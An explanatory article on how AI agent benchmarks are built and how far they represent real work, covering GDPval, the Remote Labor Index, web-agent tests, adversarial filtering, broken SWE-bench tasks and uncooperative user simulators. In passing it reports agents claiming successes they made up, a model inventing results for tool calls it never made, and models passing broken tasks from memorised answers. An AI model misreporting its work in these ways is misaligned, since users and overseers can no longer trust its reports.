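The study is more useful for finding what benchmarks omit than for deciding what to include. Its employment shares describe the whole US labour market, which no single firm's requests resemble. Its skill figures weight each occupation by how important O\*NET rates the skill, not by how often people use it. The researchers also stopped drawing tasks from a benchmark when new ones added little variety, so WorkArena contributed 300 of its 16,833 tasks, while OfficeBench contributed all 300 of its own. The benchmark shares therefore reflect the range of benchmarks that exist more than the number of tasks in them.

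### GDPval

Of the 43 benchmarks, GDPval covers the widest range of both fields and skills. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers.

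Professionals with an average of 14 years in their occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work, 30 per occupation and 1,320 in total. In a typical task, the agent receives a request and some reference files and must produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation that would take a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the agent's version with a human professional's without being told which is which, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

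The benchmark selects occupations systematically, but its tasks are not a random sample of the work done in them. Each occupation gets 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it, and the experts chose which parts of their work to write up. Other experts rated the tasks' representativeness at 4.4 out of 5 on average. That suggests the individual tasks are representative, but it can't show whether each kind of task appears as often as it does in the real work. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on knowledge that is hard to write down.

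Every request in GDPval also includes the context the agent needs. The researchers tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who writes brief instructions should therefore expect worse results than those in the benchmark.

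When GDPval came out in late 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on a public subset of 220 tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to the Epoch AI report *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

Many newer results come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 is rated 1,861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, so its ratings can't be used to work out how often a model matches human experts.

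### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closer to sampling real work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

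The researchers started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and narrowed them to 43 that suited a standard test. They then advertised in each category for freelancers willing to sell past projects, hired 358, and bought 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After the researchers checked and cleaned the projects, those that remained covered 23 of the 64 categories.

The paper is unusually open about what its index excludes. The index leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, work done in teams, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and anything its viewing software couldn't display. It also excludes customer service and tech support, so a firm can't use it to judge an agent that handles refunds.

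One exclusion conflicts with the goal of representing the market. The researchers left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of the projects, which "would not provide much information". Leaving out such projects makes sense in a test that ranks agents, but it lowers an estimate of how much remote work agents can do. If writing made up a fifth of freelance work and the best agent could do 80% of it, an agent that scored 2.5% on everything else would complete 18% of all freelance work.

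Mazeika and colleagues show that the projects take about as long as real freelance jobs. The median is 11.5 hours, in line with 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers. The projects may still differ from real jobs in type. To compare types, the researchers classified Upwork's category names instead of its jobs, and they note that actual jobs are more skewed towards software.

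At launch in October 2025, the best agent completed about six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

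Scores rose because the agents had better working conditions as well as better models. The early agents that ran in Scale AI's own scaffold had a default limit of one hour per project. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's approval or the budget ran out. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 under the July conditions, so the model also matters a great deal, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

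### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in February 2026, along with APEX-Agents, a test of office work from the recruitment company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
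| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them, with revisions to make them harder for models | Experts wrote them from their own work |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The benchmarks measure different work, and models are much better at text than at video or 3D modelling, so a reader might conclude from the first column alone that AI could do almost no paid work, or from the last alone that it could do most of it. If one agent had held both top scores, a firm whose tasks were half like GDPval's and half like the Remote Labor Index's could have expected it to complete about 39% of them.

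Task length doesn't explain the order, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but the middle score. One likely reason is that its designers revised tasks to make them harder for models, though Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks less like ordinary office work. Another is that the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and unrelated projects, as an employee might, while the other two benchmarks supply only the relevant files.

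The scaffolds also account for part of the gap in February, because the Remote Labor Index ran its agents on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't work. Brand and Burnham expected the scores to keep rising. But they thought even near-perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could replace whole jobs, because every task in all three benchmarks begins with a complete request and ends with a single delivery. Real work often involves going back and forth with the person who asked for it.

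### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

A benchmark with too many easy tasks can make a whole field look more advanced than it is, as happened with web agents. These agents use websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. Until 2025, their developers commonly reported scores on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. Developers claimed success rates close to 90% for both OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use.

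Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that WebVoyager's tasks were too simple. A language model had written many of them, using tasks from an older benchmark as examples. To check, the researchers built an agent that could only type a query into Google, open one result and look for the answer on that page. It solved 51 of 100 randomly chosen tasks.

They then assembled a harder set, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They sorted the tasks by how many steps a person needed. Of these, 83 were easy (up to five steps), 143 were medium (six to ten) and 74 were hard (eleven or more). The search-only agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample from the new set, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

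On the new benchmark, Operator scored 61.3% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%. Browser Use (30.0%) and Claude Computer Use 3.5 (29.0%) did no better than SeeAct (30.7%), a simple agent from early 2024, despite a year of development since then.

The mix of tasks explains only part of Browser Use's 60-point fall, because the grading also changed. Browser Use's WebVoyager score relied on an automatic judge, a language model that checked screenshots and the agent's final answer. In Xue and colleagues' tests, this kind of judge agreed with human graders only about 74% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, and it often accepted successes the agent had made up. The new scores come from human graders, and the researchers also told agents not to use Google. The search-only agent's 29-point fall is a cleaner estimate of the tasks' effect, because that agent worked the same way on both sets.

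Online-Mind2Web is more varied than WebVoyager, but it is not a random sample of what people do on the web. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from the original Mind2Web benchmark and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. From the rest they kept 167 that were as different from one another as possible, then added rewritten tasks, tasks from a related benchmark and 75 new ones on popular websites. They excluded ambiguous requests and sites that block automated visitors, though real users' requests would include both. So 61.3% is a better estimate than 90% of Operator's ability across many kinds of web task, but neither figure is the share of a typical person's requests it would complete.

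The new benchmark is now one of the standard tests in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied the data for most of Ndzomga's study of smaller task sets. WebVoyager is also still in use. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes widespread weaknesses in how developers test web agents on it and argues for stricter common procedures, because live websites keep changing and two runs of the same test may not be comparable.

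### Failing easy cases

Testing only hard cases can save money, but an agent that passes them may still fail cases rated as easy. This can happen when difficulty ratings come from people's completion times or from counting steps, because a case that is easy for a person can be hard for an agent. The simplest item response model assumes instead that an agent that passes the hard cases will also pass the easy ones.

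*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, tested models from three families, all now old, on questions such as sums and anagrams. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But even among easy questions, there was no range where users could rely on the larger and more heavily trained models to make no mistakes.

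In a more recent comparison of web agents on Online-Mind2Web, Operator beat Claude Computer Use 3.7 by five points overall, but Claude passed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator only 83.1%. These real measurements show the same pattern as agents A and B in the earlier refund example. Calculated from the published rates, Operator's pass rate on the medium and hard tasks combined was about 53%, and Claude's was about 43%. If easy tasks had made up more than about 57% of the benchmark instead of 28%, Claude would have ranked first. Claude's lead on the easy tasks was only six tasks out of 83, though, so it could be partly luck.

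The Remote Labor Index shows a weaker link between human effort and AI success. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken to complete them, the agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The agents couldn't reliably transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they took only minutes to do some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

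On GDPval, by contrast, the launch models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The difference probably comes from the range of work each benchmark covers. A longer task of the same kind mostly adds more chances to make mistakes, but when tasks span many kinds of work, the kind, such as listening to music or writing code, matters more than the length. Wang and colleagues likewise found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others even on simpler tasks.

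An agent that passes a firm's hardest refund cases may still fail the simplest ones. The firm therefore has to test some simple cases directly, and it needs more of them than it might expect.

### How many clean passes are enough

Suppose an agent fails a proportion $p$ of easy requests. The chance that it passes $n$ independent cases without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

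$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a test with no failures in $n$ cases would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound.

Mazeika and colleagues used this reasoning to check their evaluators. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 randomly chosen judgements and found none in which an evaluator had wrongly rejected an agent's work. They used the exact formula to report an error rate of at most 5.8%, slightly below the 6% that the shortcut gives.

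| Cases passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So 300 clean passes support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. For a firm with 7,000 easy requests a month, that could still mean up to 70 failures a month. A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Good agents will often have one, because an agent that fails one easy request in 500 has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts.

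The cases also have to be independent. If a designer writes 30 refund scenarios and changes the names and prices to make ten versions of each, 300 passes may provide little more evidence than 30, because an agent that can handle one version can probably handle the other nine. Running the same case ten times has the same drawback, though it can show whether the agent passes consistently.

Small tests can miss rare failures. Agent A fails 1% of easy requests, and a faithful sample of 100 requests from its 70/20/10 workload contains about 70 easy ones. About half of such samples would show no failures on easy requests. To support a claim that an agent fails under 1% of easy requests, the firm would need to test 300 of them, which means a faithful sample of about 430 requests.

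Some rare failures matter far more than an average suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a label for results such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 didn't lose every task, the rate over all its work must have been lower. A failure that occurs once in a hundred tasks on average won't appear in about 37% of hundred-task tests.

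Representative tests of long professional work take a lot of expert time to grade. For GDPval, OpenAI had each model attempt all 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour. Running the agents can also be expensive. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, so one run of Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost up to $36,000 before grading.

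Automatic grading would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety's attempt failed on the newest models. The center adjusted a language-model judge until its scores for four earlier agents matched the human scores of about 3%. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could help with ranking, but its scores would badly mislead a firm that needs to know how much work an agent can do.

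When a test matches a routine workload, most of its budget goes to easy cases that agents nearly always pass. In the 430-case sample, about 300 cases are easy, and agent A would fail around three of them. These easy cases do little to rank agents, but they are the firm's only direct evidence about most of its workload. The firm can spend less on them by including a larger share of hard cases and weighting the results to correct for this, but having fewer easy cases loosens the bound on how often the agent fails them.

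## Keeping only the cases that models fail

To avoid paying for easy cases, many designers run current models on a pool of candidate cases and keep only the ones the models fail. The resulting set takes longer to saturate, and designers don't have to guess which cases are hard. But a model can fail because a case is difficult, because the case is broken, or by chance, and the method doesn't distinguish between these.

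### How designers filter

The method is older than most agent benchmarks. In 2024, MMLU-Pro used it to make a harder version of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models. It ran eight small models on the old questions and dropped every question that more than four of them got right. It then increased the number of possible answers from four to as many as ten.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) applied a much stricter rule. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for prizes of up to $5,000. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The exam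 has 2,500 public questions.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a milder filter on a test of how well models judge an agent's possible next steps. The model sees two steps, such as two clicks on a web page, and picks the better one. For each situation, the researchers assembled ten pairs of steps and had three small models judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They kept the pairs that these models found moderately or very difficult. Three graduate students then removed pairs in which the wrong step was marked as better.

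OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 test for agents that search the web, has 1,266 questions with short, hard-to-find answers. The question writers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't answer them. Jason Wei and his co-authors acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out much of what real users ask for, such as long answers and help with ambiguous requests. They compare it to a programming competition, which is a useful but incomplete test of a programmer.

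### Hard cases from real traffic

A filtered set can misrepresent ordinary use even when every case comes from a real user. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its models were already close to perfect on its standard test for handling requests for forbidden content, so it introduced a harder one. The model's system card, a document that reports safety tests, described the new conversations as "representative of production data". A reader could easily have mistaken the error rates on this test for those of everyday use.

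OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the test set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The same card reports a separate estimate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations, removed identifying details, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and used software to label the new replies. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. The Decoder explains that OpenAI can check such estimates after release by repeating the measurement on real conversations. Results from the hard set can't be checked this way because they don't predict how often violations will occur.

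In one test, OpenAI does convert a hard-set result into an estimate for ordinary use. It compares replies to users with typically male and female names on more than 600 prompts that often produced biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. Because it chose these prompts to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, it divides the result by ten. This correction is rough at best, because a newer model may have different faults from GPT-4o-mini, and dividing by ten would then give the wrong estimate.

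### Selection on chance

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 cases. The designer runs it once and keeps the 500 or so cases it fails. The model's score on these cases is 0%, but on a second run it will pass about half of them, because they are no harder for it than the cases the designer threw away.

In general, if the model passes case $i$ with probability $p_i$, the case survives one round of filtering with probability $1-p_i$. The expected pass rate on a rerun is then approximately

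$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The filter removes every case that the model always passes, and the cases that it never passes can't raise its score on a rerun, so the rebound comes entirely from cases where its results vary. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases the model always passes 600, never passes 200 and passes the other 200 half the time. The filter keeps about 300 cases, made up of the 200 that the model never passes and about 100 of those it passes half the time. On a rerun, the model passes about 50 of the 300, or 17%, without having improved.

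Humanity's Last Exam shows a similar effect. Its questions were screened against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, yet these models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers. They left in the questions that models sometimes got right, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Two other features of the process may also have contributed: the screening rule allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and reviewers helped contributors refine questions after the models had failed them. A new model's 8% on such a test should be compared with what the old models score on a rerun, not with the 0% they got at selection.

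### Bias against the filter models

Filtering also penalises the models used to choose the cases, even if their results never vary between runs. Suppose two models each solve 600 of 1,000 cases. Both solve the same 500, each solves another 100 that the other can't, and both fail the remaining 300. If the designer keeps only the 400 cases that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 25%, although they scored the same on the full set.

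Agent-RewardBench's results are consistent with this bias. The three filter models averaged about 44% overall, against 49% for three other small models that Men and colleagues tested and 50% for guessing. The gap between the two groups was wider on planning, at 41% against 50%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filter models may be weaker. One of them, Pixtral, also had the best score of all twelve models on understanding web pages, so the filter clearly didn't put it behind the other models on every task.

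The bias is hard to separate from real progress, because the filter models are usually older than the models tested later. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, o1, which was a filter model, scored 7.8%, and DeepSeek-R1, which was not, scored 8.5%. The filter could easily explain that difference. It is less likely to explain all of o3-mini's lead over o1, since o3-mini scored 13.4%, but the scores don't show how much of that lead it explains.

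The same problem can affect safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production. If a developer builds a test set of such requests from an older model's failures, the newer model will tend to score better on it even if both models fail equally often in ordinary use.

### Concentration of broken cases

A broken case is one that a good agent can't pass, or can pass without doing the work. Keeping only the cases that models fail raises the share of the first kind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the grading, and a model solves 90% of the other 950. It fails 95 sound cases and all 50 broken ones, so broken cases are 5% of the original set but 34% of the filtered set.

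Better models make the problem worse, because they fail fewer sound cases:

| Model's pass rate on sound cases | Sound cases in the hard set | Broken cases in the hard set | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

An audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed problems concentrated among those that a model often failed. The benchmark has 500 problems, which OpenAI picked from 1,699 after three software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. If those are all sound, only 16% of the whole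 benchmark is flawed.

Most of the flawed problems have tests that reject correct work. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three fixes.

Some models pass even these cases, apparently because they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a setting from the release notes of a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that setting. OpenAI also got every model it probed to reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. On a hard set full of broken cases, the top score may therefore go to the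 model that has memorized the most answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer coding tasks. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic check of all 731 public tasks flagged 286 for closer review. After AI agents reviewed these tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

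This second audit started from all the tasks instead of only the failures, and it shows that models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% are sound. That model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the total. Some tasks are broken because their tests accept incomplete fixes, but the agents' review put only 4.1% of tasks mainly in that group, which is too few to account for the gap. Models must also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

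If models can pass some broken cases, fewer of those cases end up in the hard set. In the example above, if a model passed 20 of the 50 broken cases, the hard set would contain the other 30 and 95 sound cases. Broken cases would then make up 24% of the hard set instead of 34%, which is still nearly five times their share of the pool.

### When the answers are hard to check

Very hard questions also tend to contain errors from the start, because few people can check them. When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, the share rose to the 42% mentioned earlier. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected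 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The Tier 4 changes affected 38% of that tier's original 50 problems.

The original estimate was probably low because a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as a hard problem until a person or model can solve it. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had much less time than that. Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. The organisers later paid readers who found errors and had students fully solve a sample of the questions. After two rounds of checks on 200 questions each, they estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set.

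Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because reviewers can miss evidence. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper. On a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% after several reviewers discussed the answers, but it would have been 25% if one expert's dissent had been enough to count as disagreement. Still, if all the disputed answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

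### The dispute over adversarial datasets

Researchers argued about this method well before anyone used it on agents. They called the resulting datasets adversarial because their builders try to fool a model, although the finished cases usually contain no attacker.

In the 2020 paper *Adversarial NLI*, Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write statements about short passages. A model had to decide whether the passage supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The writers saw the model's answer immediately and could keep trying until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked the answer marked as correct. The researchers did this in three rounds, with stronger models each time.

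The model that the writers worked against in the first round scored zero on that round's test set by design. In later rounds, the writers worked against a pool of closely related models, which also scored below chance. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses shared by a whole class of models. Training on the new cases also improved results on older datasets.

Douwe Kiela and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 with Dynabench, an online platform for collecting such cases continuously. They pointed out that models matched human scores on fixed benchmarks within a year or two, yet still failed on simple examples and in real use. The benchmark stays hard if people keep writing new cases against the latest models.

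Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected the same year, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that a good benchmark measures a particular ability, and that making current models score badly doesn't help it do that. A filter can remove every case that tests a skill the filter model already has, even if that skill is essential to the task. The benchmark then can't show whether a later model has the skill.

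Jason Phang, Bowman and two colleagues tested the method later in 2021, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models to filter existing test sets. Stronger filters produced harder sets, but the ranking of the models could change a great deal with the choice of filter. The filtered sets also had too many cases on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most doubtful labels. In smaller experiments on datasets that people had written against a particular model, including Adversarial NLI, that model's performance fell more than that of other models.

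In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues had already conceded that the cases might become unnatural and that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. They argued that a varied group of models is a reasonable substitute as long as those models are already good at the task. They also relied on people to check the labels, and on new rounds of collection to correct the bias of earlier ones.

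These replies are more convincing for short-text benchmarks than for agent benchmarks. Almost anyone can check in a minute whether a statement follows from a passage, so mistakes in Adversarial NLI are fairly easy to catch. Agent tasks are harder to check. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of flawed ones still remained. Supporters make a good case that collecting cases a model fails exposes its weaknesses, but Phang and colleagues give good reason to distrust a ranking based on those cases.

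### Reducing the side effects

Using filter models from several developers keeps the bias from penalizing only one company's models. Models that weren't used as filters still have an advantage, so a leaderboard should mark which models were used.

But adding filters concentrates the broken cases further. Suppose three models each solve 90% of the 950 sound cases in the earlier example, and a case stays only if all three fail it. Then 95 sound cases remain if the models fail the same ones, but only about one remains, alongside 50 broken cases, if their failures are unrelated. Real models fall between these extremes. A softer rule, like MMLU-Pro's, keeps more of the sound cases.

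To correct for cases that a model failed by chance, the designer can discard the results used for filtering and run every model again, including those used to filter. She can also require several failures before keeping a case. In the earlier mix, where the model always passed 600 cases, never passed 200 and passed 200 half the time, requiring three failures in a row instead of one cuts the pass rate on the rerun from 17% to about 6%. Requiring more failures only helps if there are hard cases to find. If the model has a 50% chance of passing every case, it will still pass about half of the remaining cases after any number of rounds.

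Finding broken cases requires human checks, ideally by someone who tries to solve each case without seeing the official answer. BrowseComp's developers did this with people from the group that wrote the questions. They gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours. When they found an answer, it matched the official one about 86% of the time, so some of the official answers may be wrong. The check provides little evidence about whether the unsolved questions are broken or just very hard.

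A designer with a limited budget should check the failures first. In the example with 50 impossible cases, reviewing the model's 145 failures would find all 50, while reviewing 145 cases at random would find about seven. But she can find tests that are too lenient only by reviewing passes.

She should also keep a random sample of the cases the filter rejected. Suppose she has removed the 50 broken cases, leaving 95 that the old model fails and 855 that it passes. A new agent passes 38 of the 95, so the score on the hard set rises from 0% to 40%. She then runs the new agent on a random sample of 100 of the 855 rejected cases, and it fails three. If that rate holds for the rest, the new agent passes about 91% of the 950 cases, compared with 90% for the old model.

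With a sample of only 100, the new agent's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 93%, so she can't tell whether it is better or worse overall without testing more of the rejected cases. Even then, the result would describe her pool of candidates, which matches a firm's real requests only if she drew the pool from them at random.

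## Adding users who do not cooperate

A random sample of past requests shows what customers want, but not how they would respond to a new agent's questions. To test a full conversation, most designers have a language model, called a user simulator, play the customer. Simulators tend to be patient, polite and well organised, so nearly every test case has a cooperative user unless the designer intervenes.

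### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known benchmark of this kind, *τ-bench*, at the customer-service company Sierra. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. A language model plays the customer, following a short instruction that the agent can't see, and the conversation continues until the customer ends it.

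In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out both savings, tell her the amounts, and return the bottle, which saves her more.

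The agent must pass two automatic checks. The final database must match the one the designers expected, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer needed (here, the figures 54.04 and 41.64). Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass both checks and still break the rules, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

The database check works only if each task has a single right outcome. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulator might choose a different card each time. The designers therefore kept rewriting the instructions until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones that agents rarely or never passed. This makes grading easy and objective, but it also means that the simulated customers know exactly what they want.

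Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o passed about 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its chance of passing a task in all eight attempts was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, its chance of passing all eight would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o must pass some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and its 61% average depends on how many of each kind the designers wrote.

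Some instructions give the customer a mood, as with the woman with the water bottle, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". But Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) point out in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that standard simulators still favour likely, cooperative replies. As a result, even many runs of the same task may never show how an agent copes with a customer who loses her temper or sends half a sentence.

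### Four kinds of resistant customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulator that can play four kinds of difficult customer, which they drew from marketing research and records of real chatbot conversations. The first asks for things the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The second makes off-topic remarks and complains if the agent ignores them. The third gets angry when the agent fails or takes too long, and stays cynical from then on. The fourth sends incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or a sentence that stops halfway.

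A customer who never gives her order number would make the task impossible for any agent. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split each customer's goal into pieces of information and track which ones the simulator has given the agent. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, the software makes it supply the rest. If it sends only half a sentence, the software treats the missing half as unsent and has the simulator supply it later. A language model then checks the whole conversation, and the researchers regenerate any conversation in which the agent didn't receive everything it needed. If this check is reliable, the remaining failures come from how the agent handled the customer.

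The researchers ran five models on 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel and restaurant bookings, and 157 from τ-bench. Each model made four attempts at each scenario and passed if the final database was correct. The table gives the pass rates as percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Off-topic | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
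| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| | Qwen3-235b | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| | Qwen3-30b | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| | Qwen3-235b | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| | Qwen3-30b | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
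| | Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Off-topic talk lowered pass rates the most, by an average of 29.1% across both benchmarks relative to their level with cooperative users. Incomplete messages lowered them by about 18%, unavailable services by 12% and impatience by 11%. These are relative drops, so GPT-4.1-nano's fall from 12.0% to 6.8% on τ-bench counts as 43%. In percentage points, the average drop from off-topic talk was about 11.

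### The same ranking with different failures

Within each benchmark, the five models keep the same order in every column, partly because their scores are so far apart. With cooperative customers, neighbouring models differ by at least 14 points on MultiWOZ and at least four on τ-bench. Closely matched models might well change places. Shim and colleagues also tried their simulator on ColBench, where users and agents work on tasks without outside tools. There, GPT-4.1-mini led GPT-4.1-nano by 50.3% to 46.1% with cooperative users but trailed by 45.4% to 46.2% with impatient ones, though the second gap is small enough to be chance.

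Uncooperative customers changed how the agents failed as well as how often. When customers asked for unavailable services, several models kept looking up the same documentation until they ran short of steps, while Qwen3-235b invented results for tool calls it hadn't made. When customers chatted, agents more often forgot to make the booking. Agents apologized repeatedly to angry customers, which used up steps and gave the customers more reason to be angry.

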